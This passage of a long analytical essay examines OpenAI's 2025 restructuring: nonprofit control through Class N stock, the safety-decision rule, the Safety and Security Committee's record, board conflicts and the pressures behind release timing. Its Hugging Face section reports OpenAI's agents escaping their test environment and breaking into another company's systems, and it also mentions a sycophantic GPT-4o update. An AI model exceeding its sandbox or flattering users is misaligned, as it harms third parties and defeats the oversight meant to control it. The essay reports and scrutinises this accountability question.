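Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. By early December 2026 there was no report of a ruling on an appeal. Musk's company xAI appealed to the same court in July 2026 in a separate trade-secret case, according to MLex's *xAI appealing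 dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### What changed in October 2025

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the two attorneys general agreed not to object. The business became OpenAI Group PBC. The table compares the result with the old structure and with the plan OpenAI had dropped.

| | Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | PBC since 28 October 2025 |
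|---|---|---|---|
| What directors must put first | The mission, in every decision | Nothing; they balance the mission against shareholders' and others' interests | The mission alone in safety and security decisions; otherwise they balance the same interests |
| Who chooses the company's directors | The nonprofit managed the company itself | Shareholders, including the nonprofit | The nonprofit appoints all of them; it can also remove them, as can two thirds of shareholders |
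| Limits on returns | Caps, with the excess going to the nonprofit | None expected | None |
| Ownership | Nonprofit reportedly about 2%, plus everything above the caps | Nonprofit reportedly 9–19% | Nonprofit 26%, Microsoft about 27%, employees and other investors 47% |
| Public reports on the mission | No specific requirement | None required by Delaware law | At least one a year |

The ownership figures in the last column come from OpenAI's *Our structure* and are as of the deal's closing. When OpenAI announced the new arrangement in May, Taylor called it "extremely close" to the old one. That description is fair for who appoints the directors, but less so for what they must do and what investors can earn.

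OpenAI made many of its promises in separate agreements with Delaware and California. The California agreement is a contract that neither side can end without the other's consent, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute over it. A member of the public who thinks OpenAI has broken it would have to persuade the state's attorney general to act.

### Control through Class N stock

The nonprofit controls the PBC through Class N stock, a special kind of share that only the nonprofit holds. The stock gives it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors, as well as the right to remove them. The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval before it can do any of the following:

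- change its public benefit, which is the mission, or its governance guidelines
- sell the company or a large part of its assets
- issue more Class N stock, or create other shares that can vote for directors, with an exception for some acquisitions
- change its rules in a way that particularly harms the holder of Class N stock

These powers do not depend on the nonprofit's 26% stake. Campaigners writing in Fortune (2026) stressed that Class N stock is separate from the nonprofit's ordinary shares. The nonprofit could sell every ordinary share it owns, or see new investors dilute its stake to almost nothing, and it would still choose the board. It would lose that power only if its own directors gave up the Class N stock.

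Shareholders have a weaker power. They can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes matched the ownership figures above, shareholders other than the nonprofit would hold 74%, enough to remove a director against its wishes. Without Microsoft they would hold only 47%, so they would need Microsoft's support. Even then, the nonprofit would choose the replacement. The power is therefore hard to use, but a director who often puts the mission ahead of returns might still worry about it, especially if the nonprofit's stake shrinks.

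A bigger problem is that the two boards are almost the same. When the deal closed, seven of the nonprofit's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI said this would avoid "fragmented governance". The overlap also meant that most of the nonprofit's directors were judging themselves when they assessed the PBC's board.

The campaigners thought even conscientious people would find this difficult. They warned that if most directors were loyal mainly to the PBC, Class N stock would do little except protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times had suggested a similar use for the stock in February.

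The attorneys general tried to reduce the problem. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least one more director would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and that directors who sit on both boards would take annual training in their different duties. The PBC's lawyers and chief compliance officer provide the training. A majority of the PBC's directors must also be independent of its management, but the PBC's board decides who counts as independent.

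OpenAI must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or any significant loss of its Class N rights. Bonta can hire experts to examine the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. He doesn't have a veto, so if he objected he would probably have to go to court. Three weeks is a short time to prepare a case against one of the world's most valuable companies.

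### The rule for safety decisions

The directors of an ordinary PBC may let shareholders' returns outweigh safety, as long as they have honestly balanced the two. But when OpenAI's directors deal with safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders "or any other interest". OpenAI had to put this rule in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company.

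The SSC gives the nonprofit a way to enforce the rule. It remains a committee of the nonprofit, and a contract with the PBC gives it an "effective approval right" over safety and security decisions. It can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks, and it can block the model's release even if the model has passed OpenAI's own safety thresholds. This matters because companies write their thresholds in advance and can get them wrong. For instance, the committee could have stopped the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which had passed its tests.

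Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, cannot be a director of the PBC. He can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors receive, along with anything else they are given about safety. If the nonprofit and the PBC disagree about how much staff time or technology the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides, and the PBC must provide that amount free of charge.

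All this depends on what counts as a safety or security decision, which OpenAI has not publicly defined. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that outsiders therefore cannot tell which decisions the committee has a right to approve. A September 2024 board document sets out the committee's powers in more detail, but OpenAI has not published it either.

Whether to release a model that could help people make biological weapons is plainly a safety decision, while the monthly price of ChatGPT normally isn't. Many decisions fall in between. The sycophancy of the GPT-4o update, for example, had seemed to testers to be a matter of tone and style. If the board had considered the update beforehand, it could have treated it as product design and weighed the effect on growth. It would have had to ignore growth only if someone had recognised the danger in time. Adverts beside personal conversations,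 lobbying against AI laws and the choice of a release date are similarly hard to classify.

OpenAI's 2019 voting rule on conflicts of interest was similarly vague, but the mission came first then no matter how the board classified a decision. Now the classification determines whether directors may consider profit.

### What the nonprofit gave up in money

Under the caps, the nonprofit was last in line for OpenAI's profits. As an ordinary shareholder, it now benefits from the first dollar.

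Let *V* be the total that OpenAI eventually pays out and *C* the sum of everyone's caps. The nonprofit once received *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* was smaller than *C*. It now receives 0.26*V*. The old rule pays it more when

***V* − *C* > 0.26*V*, which means *V* > *C* ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35*C*.**

If *C* is $250 billion, the least it could be according to OpenAI's testimony, the results are:

| Total payouts | Nonprofit under the old rule | Nonprofit with 26% |
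|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | nothing | $26 billion |
| $250 billion | nothing | $65 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $500 billion | $250 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit is better off under the new rule if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much worse off if the company becomes one of the most profitable in history. If OpenAI was right that AGI could create far more value than the company would owe investors, the nonprofit has given up most of the excess.

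Nobody knows which row will come true, so the old claim's value depended heavily on unlikely outcomes. Suppose there was a 90% chance that OpenAI would pay out $200 billion and a 10% chance of $5 trillion. Under the old rule, the nonprofit would most likely have received nothing, but its average payout would have been $475 billion. With a 26% share, it would receive about $177 billion on average. If the larger outcome were only $1 trillion, the averages would be almost equal, at $75 billion under the old rule and $73 billion with the 26% share.

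Before the deal closed, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, Transformer reported. He thought the nonprofit was selling its claim on the enormous profits that would follow if AGI went well, and that "they shouldn't sell it cheap". In the table, the old rule gives the nonprofit exactly half at $500 billion, OpenAI's valuation that month. That doesn't prove him right, because a valuation is today's price for uncertain future profits.

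Taylor (2025) argued the opposite in *Built to benefit everyone*, writing that the nonprofit now has a "direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The nonprofit planned to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and on protecting society from the risks of AI. It had only about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025, and a charity can reasonably prefer a smaller sum that it can spend soon to a larger one that might never come.

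The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Rising caps.** After ten annual rises of 20%, Microsoft's $60 billion limit would have been about $372 billion. If nothing else changed, payouts would then have had to reach about $760 billion, not $338 billion, before the old rule paid more.
- **New investors.** Under the old structure, each new round would have added to *C*. Under the new one, it reduces the nonprofit's percentage. At 20%, for example, the old rule would pay more once payouts passed 1.25*C*.
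- **The small stake the nonprofit already had.** Its reported 2% would slightly improve its results under the old rule.
- **The warrant.** A warrant is a right to receive shares later if certain conditions are met. The nonprofit will get "significant additional equity" if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

If OpenAI is extremely successful, the warrant could return some of what the nonprofit lost. A tenfold rise in the share price would take OpenAI's value from $500 billion to $5 trillion, or more if it issued new shares. The further the price rises above that target, the more shares the nonprofit receives. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares, so outsiders can't compare the warrant with the nonprofit's old claim. PitchBook (2026) noted that investors also can't work out how much the warrant would dilute them.

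The nonprofit's tax filing shows that at the end of 2025 it held shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. If those rights are the warrant, the warrant was worth roughly $26.8 billion, about a sixth of the total.

Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant could tempt the nonprofit to favour speed when the public needed caution, and that this could affect the SSC's judgement. The old structure also rewarded the nonprofit for enormous growth, but it had no deadline. The warrant depends only on the price at the end of 15 years, so it will be worthless if OpenAI takes 20 years to reach the target price. But this also means the nonprofit gains nothing from the warrant if a quick success ends in disaster before the 15 years are up.

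### Did the mission lose the word "safely"?

The nonprofit reportedly removed the word "safely" from the description of its mission in its tax filings. To critics, this looked like an admission that safety no longer came first.

The legal change was smaller than that suggests, because a charity's mission is defined in its certificate of incorporation and only described on its tax form. OpenAI agreed with California that the mission in the nonprofit's certificate would not change and that the PBC would have the same mission. The rule about safety decisions has its own clause in the PBC's certificate, so it applies however the nonprofit describes its mission on a tax form.

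OpenAI says it adopted the shorter wording around 2019, when it rephrased its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and that it planned to do this mainly by trying to build safe AGI. Jennings's office, which would have to enforce the mission in Delaware, still describes it as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology.

The wording does matter as a sign of how OpenAI sees itself. In a March 2025 submission to the US government, it described its mission as ensuring that "as AI advances, it benefits everyone", and said it built AI to help people solve hard problems. Not For Private Gain thought a reader could conclude from this that making useful products was the main way to fulfil the mission, so that almost any popular product would count as progress. The campaigners were glad that the attorneys general had made the PBC adopt the Charter, which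 describes the mission in older and stricter terms. But the PBC's certificate doesn't include the Charter, so they did not think the Charter's promise to stop competing and help a safer rival was legally binding.

### Rescue or retreat?

Whether the nonprofit's control survived depends largely on what the outcome is compared with. Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have had no special say in OpenAI's safety decisions or in the choice of directors, and the attorneys general would have lost almost all their power to oversee the business. The campaigners, who had fought that plan, called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on it. Taylor went further, saying that OpenAI had the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

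Under the old structure, the nonprofit's mission came before profit in every decision the company made. The PBC's directors may now weigh shareholders' returns when they set prices, design adverts, choose which products to build or decide how to lobby governments, unless the decision also concerns safety. The nonprofit also lost its special right to govern AGI. The campaigners concluded that the restructuring "plainly does not advance" the nonprofit's mission.

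The old duty had not protected OpenAI from commercial pressure. While it was in force, employees worked toward a revenue target to keep Microsoft investing, and managers launched ChatGPT without telling the board. OpenAI would probably have made many of the same business decisions under either set of rules.

The restructuring made those decisions harder to challenge. Previously, an attorney general could have asked the nonprofit's directors to show that any choice served the mission better than the alternatives. For most choices, the PBC's directors can now answer that they considered everyone's interests and struck a reasonable balance. In return, the attorneys general gained regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, advance notice of major changes and specific promises they can enforce. They may therefore supervise OpenAI more closely, but over a narrower range of decisions.

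The restructuring also made it much easier for OpenAI to sell shares to the public. By June 2026, less than a month after defeating Musk, it had filed confidential plans to do so. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had few other places to find the enormous sums it needed. If the sale goes ahead, many more people will own shares in a company whose directors they can't appoint. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that, after the sale, the nonprofit will keep its Class N powers and the SSC its contractual right to halt a release.

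## Has the nonprofit used its control since 2025?

Since the October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit has appointed new directors to OpenAI's business. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has also delayed some models, though some of those delays may have come before the restructuring. Outsiders know very little else about how the nonprofit has used its control.

### The committee's delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, at the Musk trial in May 2026. According to a September 2026 assessment by the campaigners at Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times it had asked for more information before its final review, and waiting for the answers had also delayed the model. Kolter said the company had not pushed back.

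Kolter was under oath, so the delays very probably happened. But the public doesn't know which models they affected, how long they lasted, what worried the committee or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter had chaired the committee for more than a year by November 2025, so his testimony could cover about twenty months, only a third of them after the restructuring.

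The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has only asked for things they could easily accept. The committee may have real influence even though it has made just two formal requests, because managers who expect hard questions may hold back a doubtful model before the committee has to intervene.

Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's job covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential dangers. Fortune gave the example of a chatbot so badly designed that it harmed people's mental health. OpenAI has not said whether it agrees with him.

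OpenAI's most visible delay came in August 2026, when it slowed its work on Astra. The company voluntarily told the White House about the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The committee may have asked for the slowdown, or managers may have decided on it themselves. OpenAI released Astra in early September. The committee has the final say on releases, as the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) noted, so it must at least have allowed this one.

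### Who sits on the board

In July 2026, the nonprofit added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run the banks Nubank and BNY, to its board, and both also joined the board of the public benefit corporation (PBC). The two boards were already almost identical, and the additions left Kolter as the only one of ten directors who served only the nonprofit.

Not For Private Gain counted six of those ten as having business ties to OpenAI or its market. The Cerebras entry below comes from the *OpenAI Report Card*.

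| Director | Business tie |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Holds stakes in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the energy company Helion and the chipmaker Cerebras |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer; also holds shares in Cerebras |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
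| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |

Some of these ties are much more troubling than others. A bank that buys OpenAI's products may want reliable models as much as new ones, but a supplier of chips or electricity gains directly when OpenAI expands. About two months after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras. OpenAI was also in talks to buy power from Helion, in which Altman's stake was worth about $1.7 billion. The *OpenAI Report Card* puts his total holdings in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. These investments give him a financial reason to want OpenAI to grow quickly, even though he has described himself as its one executive without equity.

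The states require most of the PBC's directors to be independent. The company easily complies if that only means not working for OpenAI, since Altman is the only director who does. If business ties also counted against a director, six of the nine who then sat on both boards would not qualify. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. The House Oversight Committee opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general asked the SEC, the federal securities regulator, to look into Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

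On 9 September 2026, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano as the second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board, about six weeks before the states' deadline for doing so. While working at OpenAI, Christiano pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a central method for training chatbots. He left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether an AI model might threaten its makers.

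In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years.

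The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the appointment looked like public relations because it came during an uproar over safety. Publicity may explain the timing, but a company that wanted only good publicity could have chosen someone less likely to embarrass it.

The other nine directors can outvote Christiano and Kolter on the full board. Christiano has more influence on the SSC, which he also joined. The committee had four members in November 2025. Kolter was then the only director who wasn't on the PBC's board, so the other three must have sat on both boards. If those three are still members, two of the committee's five members are now directors of the nonprofit but not of the PBC.

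### Who does the overseeing?

All the committee's members are part-time directors, so they need someone to read test results, question engineers and follow up on their requests. The nonprofit hired its first full-time employees in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The employees it named work on grants or general operations, including Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs its programme on protecting society from AI's risks, and Jacob Trefethen, who runs its health programme. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any employee was dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit also had no chief executive.

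The committee may be borrowing staff from the company under its agreement to provide free staff and technology. OpenAI hasn't published that agreement or said what it has provided. Borrowed staff would know the models well, but they would be checking the work of their own managers. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had a similar problem, because they depended on him and other executives for most of what they knew about the company.

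Outside assessors will give the committee another source of information, and so could employees who are willing to speak up. The committee needs such employees because it has no investigators of its own, but the dismissals of October 2026 may have made speaking up harder. In their letter to the committee, Korbak and colleagues wrote that employees no longer knew where the line was.

At the trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it did not and said that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety", whereas the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization".

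He was answering a question about research, and nobody expects the nonprofit to run its own laboratory. As a general description, though, his answer leaves out most of what the nonprofit agreed to do. The state agreements give it roles that a grantmaking organisation doesn't have: appointing the PBC's directors, deciding whether to approve changes to the company's mission, and reviewing the company's safety practices through a committee that can stop a release. The OpenAI Foundation's home page gave a similar impression in October 2026. It presented three programmes, on health, resilience to AI and civil society, all of which help outside projects rather than supervise OpenAI.

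### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating its models, they broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This was the most serious test yet of the new arrangements, because the states had left the nonprofit in control of safety and security.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Who decided | What is known of the SSC's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Noticed agents breaking the rules of their test environment but missed the significance | An internal team | Nothing |
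| 27 June | Let the test continue after a security alert | On-call staff | Nothing |
| 7 July | Restarted hacking tests after repairing a server | Not named | Nothing |
| 21 July | Announced that its models were responsible and tightened its controls | Not named | OpenAI was briefing it regularly on the new controls |
| Late July | Reviewed the incident with outside advisers | Not named | Oversight of the review |
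| 26 August | Published a technical report | Not named | OpenAI had said it would discuss the findings with the committee |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the June decision, and OpenAI (2026) describes the committee's role. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

All the SSC's known involvement therefore came after the attack. The committee may have been informed before then, but OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone told the directors about the earlier escapes, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to explain this. ifeng reported that, by 10 September, Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's incidents and OpenAI had not answered journalists' questions about his position.

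It is also unclear how soon OpenAI could have told the committee about the attack. In its July statement, the company wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. That is hard to reconcile with the week it took OpenAI to recognise that its own models were responsible. The team may have noticed the activity without connecting it to Hugging Face.

The committee's best-known power, halting a launch, would not have prevented the attack, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee would have had to use its wider authority over how OpenAI develops and tests models, for instance by insisting that staff stop a test whenever a model gets out. The agreements do give it oversight of safety practices during development, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it had used that authority before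 July.

The incident also exposed a gap in the rule that directors must consider only the mission when they make safety decisions. The rule applies to directors, but on-call staff chose to let the test continue. It could have affected their choice only if the directors had already given clear instructions about when to stop a test or whom to wake up. Not For Private Gain lists the rule as one that OpenAI may have broken, but the published evidence doesn't show that any director knew about the danger in June, or that any director put revenue ahead of safety. The evidence fits a simpler failure, in which the people with the authority to protect the mission may never have heard about the problem.

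Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis mostly concerns how the agents worked together. Their assignment excluded the decision of 27 June and the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own models' work, both of which matter for judging the company's managers and the SSC.

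State and federal investigators can look further. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, including California's. They argue that investigators who concentrate on "rogue" models risk giving OpenAI a defence, and should examine the test environment and management's decisions instead. This seems right for the nonprofit too, since a committee can change the instructions given to staff but can't discipline a model.

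Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. His interest in the company predates the attack. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026) wrote in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that his office had confirmed an ongoing investigation in reply to their coalition's public records request. Their article appeared the day after OpenAI revealed its part in the attack, so that investigation was very probably about something else.

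Bonta negotiated the arrangement he may now have to judge. If he found that the nonprofit had neglected its duties, people would also ask why he had accepted an overseer with so few staff. But unlike campaigners and journalists, he has the legal power to demand the documents that would show what the committee knew. His investigation was still open in November.

### The state agreements after a year

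In September 2026, Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI against 20 terms of its agreements with California and Delaware:

| Verdict | Terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; the nonprofit's Class N stock; the SSC's power to halt a release |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general; training for directors who sit on both boards |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
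| Uncertain | 1 | Independent committees for audit, pay and nominations |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission in safety decisions; resources for the nonprofit; a majority of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board; an annual report |

The largest group is "presumed compliant", which mostly means the campaigners found no sign of a breach and had no way to check. Four of the five confirmed terms required OpenAI to keep something unchanged, such as its headquarters or the text of its mission. Only the fifth, on halting releases, involved the nonprofit restraining the company, and the evidence for it was Kolter's testimony.

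Christiano's appointment has since settled one of the two open terms. The other, the PBC's first annual report on its progress towards the mission, does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. If the year began when the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, the report was by then more than five weeks late, though OpenAI could argue that a report on a full year has to come some time after the year ends.

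The delay matters because the report is the one regular account of the company's conduct that OpenAI owes the public. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain wanted it to cover eight subjects, including how OpenAI defines a safety decision, when the SSC had used its powers, and whether the committee had reviewed a contract with the Pentagon. The agreement doesn't oblige OpenAI to answer these questions, so it could publish a report mostly about charity and still claim to have met the term.

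### The Foundation's money

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, with about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a December 2026 New York Times report that Slashdot quotes. Other estimates differ because OpenAI's value has risen and because some leave out the nonprofit's rights to further shares.

| Value | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
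| about $130 billion | October 2025 | A 26% stake, without the warrant for more shares |
| $167 billion | End of 2025 | $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more |
| $190–221 billion | March 2026 | A stake of between 22.3% and 26%, without the warrant |

The first figure is OpenAI's own. The last is a range that Not For Private Gain calculated after investors valued the company at $852 billion. The lower end assumes that OpenAI issued new shares for all of the $122 billion it raised that month, which would have diluted the nonprofit's stake to 22.3%. The higher end assumes no dilution.

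Almost none of this is cash. Fortune (2026) found in the nonprofit's tax filings that its spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its capped-profit company. In 2025 the nonprofit gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. Nearly all of that came from one programme for local charities, which paid for work such as mental health support for veterans and teaching people about AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

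Giving then rose sharply. In March 2026 the nonprofit said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. ifeng (2026), again citing The New York Times, reported that by December the nonprofit had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of that.

Even $1 billion is about 0.6% of $167 billion. A private foundation, which usually gets its money from one family or company, would have to pay out about 5% a year, or roughly $8 billion. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains that the nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity, so this minimum doesn't apply. Not For Private Gain thought the slow pace was odd for an organisation whose leaders believe AGI is close. Altman had said in August that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

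However, the nonprofit has good reasons not to hurry. It hired its first full-time staff in March and would probably waste a lot of money if it tried to give away $8 billion by the following spring. It would also have to raise the cash by selling shares in OpenAI, which will be much easier if the company goes public.

The campaigners were more convincing when they argued that the nonprofit may be covering the business's expenses. In June the nonprofit became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing to the same project from their businesses. If OpenAI's business would otherwise have paid, the nonprofit's grant saved shareholders money without adding anything to the charity's work.

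OpenAI's proposal that AI companies each give the US government 5% of their equity could involve a much larger sum. OpenAI hasn't said whether it would issue new shares, which would dilute every owner, or whether the shares could come from the nonprofit's holding. If the nonprofit gave up its own shares, Microsoft and the other investors would lose nothing. The nonprofit's board would have to consider that choice, and nine of its eleven directors also serve on the company's board.

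### Judging the first year

Not For Private Gain credits OpenAI for the grants, the well-qualified people it hired and the delays Kolter described, but warns that the nonprofit may not be overseeing the company independently enough to prevent serious harm. The campaigners spent much of 2025 fighting OpenAI's plans, so they have a reason to look for failures, but they cite a source for almost every claim and say when they are presuming something. Their strongest criticism is about the missing staff, and OpenAI could easily answer it by naming the people who work for the committee.

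The *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher, calling it "never realistic" to expect directors who serve both boards to put the mission ahead of profit. Aguilar and Bracy want the SEC to pause OpenAI's sale of shares or attach conditions to it until the company discloses the risks of its structure. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 charities, unions and philanthropic groups, some of which might benefit if a more independent nonprofit gave more away.

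Scholars have less to gain from the argument, though they rely on the same limited public information. Lévesque concludes that financial interests prevail at all the leading AI companies. This is too sweeping if it means every decision, because OpenAI delayed Astra at considerable cost, but it may be right about the general tendency. Another scholar, Alnoor Ebrahim, told Fortune (2026) that it would be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither organisation's mission mentions it. The separate rule on safety decisions partly answers this objection, but someone still has to find out what the directors considered.

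OpenAI's leaders say that the arrangement works. Taylor has argued that the nonprofit remains in control and that its stake grows as the company succeeds. He chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, so he has reason to reassure investors and regulators. The growing stake also isn't evidence of oversight, since the nonprofit's shares would gain value from OpenAI's growth even if the nonprofit never questioned a release.

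Christiano was encouraged that the other members of the SSC took the risks seriously, but he wrote that people should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee has so far given the public little to verify. Kolter disclosed the committee's two formal requests for delay while testifying in a lawsuit that OpenAI had tried to get dismissed.

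## Does revenue explain the pressure, or does competition?

OpenAI has hurried some of its releases, and in 2026 it slowed parts of its research. The four common explanations for the hurry predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI needs revenue and capital | Companies with other sources of money hurry less |
| OpenAI fears that a rival will take the lead or the market | Launches follow rivals' launches, and all the leading companies hurry |
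| OpenAI believes that early release serves its mission | Frequent, gradual releases whatever rivals do, with more caution as models become more dangerous |
| Particular leaders choose speed | Similar companies behave differently under different leaders |

More than one of these can be true at once.

### The argument for releasing early

OpenAI says it releases models early because this makes AI safer, a policy it calls iterative deployment. Its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that nobody can plan for AGI in the abstract, because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong. It says a company should therefore release weaker systems first, so that it can see what goes wrong and fix it while the stakes are low, and so that people and governments have time to adapt. On this view, a company that kept everything secret until it had AGI might have only one chance to get things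 right.

The argument depends on AI improving gradually. OpenAI says in its 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump. In that case, developers would learn little about it from today's models, and the best way to practice for it would be to treat those models with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI says it did this in 2019, when it initially held back the language model GPT-2. It now expects AGI to be one point in a long series of systems, each providing lessons about the next, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

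Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with the smallest version. Brundage thought this was already a careful example of iterative deployment.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update supports both sides. Users exposed a problem within days that OpenAI's tests had missed, but hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT at the time. The Hugging Face attack is harder to fit into the argument, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage.

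Belief in iterative deployment can explain why OpenAI releases models often, but it doesn't explain why testers had only days with o3. The 2025 post promises assessments before and after release, and a company could test each model for another month and still release its models gradually. In 2023 OpenAI named "accelerating an unsafe race" as a possible reason to change its plans.

OpenAI wrote in its 2023 essay that its cap on returns, which it removed two years later, reduced the incentive to "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". It evidently thought then that the hope of unlimited profit could make a company reckless.

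### Do OpenAI's launches follow its rivals'?

Several of OpenAI's launches came close to something a rival did:

| Date | OpenAI's release | What a rival did | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Anthropic was reportedly building a chatbot | OpenAI expected few users |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Google had released Gemini 3 in November | OpenAI had already built the model |
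| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same day | Neither company could have built its model in response |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 the same day | The US government also influenced release dates |

The February pair comes from Tech Newsday's *OpenAI and Anthropic go head-to-head with same-day AI model launches* (2026) and the July pair from Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. Platformer's columnist joked that lately the only important question about a new model had been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it.

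GPT-5.2 is the best-documented case. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports that executives told reporters it would be wrong to see the model as a response to Gemini 3. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) gives their claim some support, reporting that customers including Notion, Shopify and Zoom had been trying GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so it existed before Altman declared the code red on 1 December.

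That shows Gemini 3 didn't cause OpenAI to build the model, but it may still have affected the launch date. OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 less than a month earlier. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* also notes that some employees reportedly wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2. A blog post, Tech Trenches' *When Announcements Replace Innovation*, puts the launch two to three weeks ahead of schedule. Most likely, the model was coming anyway, and competition moved the launch up by a few weeks at most.

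Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared several code reds before this one, whenever it wanted staff to focus on one goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

Coincidence could also explain some of the dates. Suppose OpenAI had four main rivals and each released an important model every two months, on random days. About 60% of all dates would fall within two weeks after one of those 24 yearly releases, so a launch soon after a rival's is weak evidence of a reaction. A rival would release something on the same day only about 6% of the time, so the two same-day launches of 2026 are more suggestive. But companies avoid weekends and holidays, which makes same-day launches more likely by chance.

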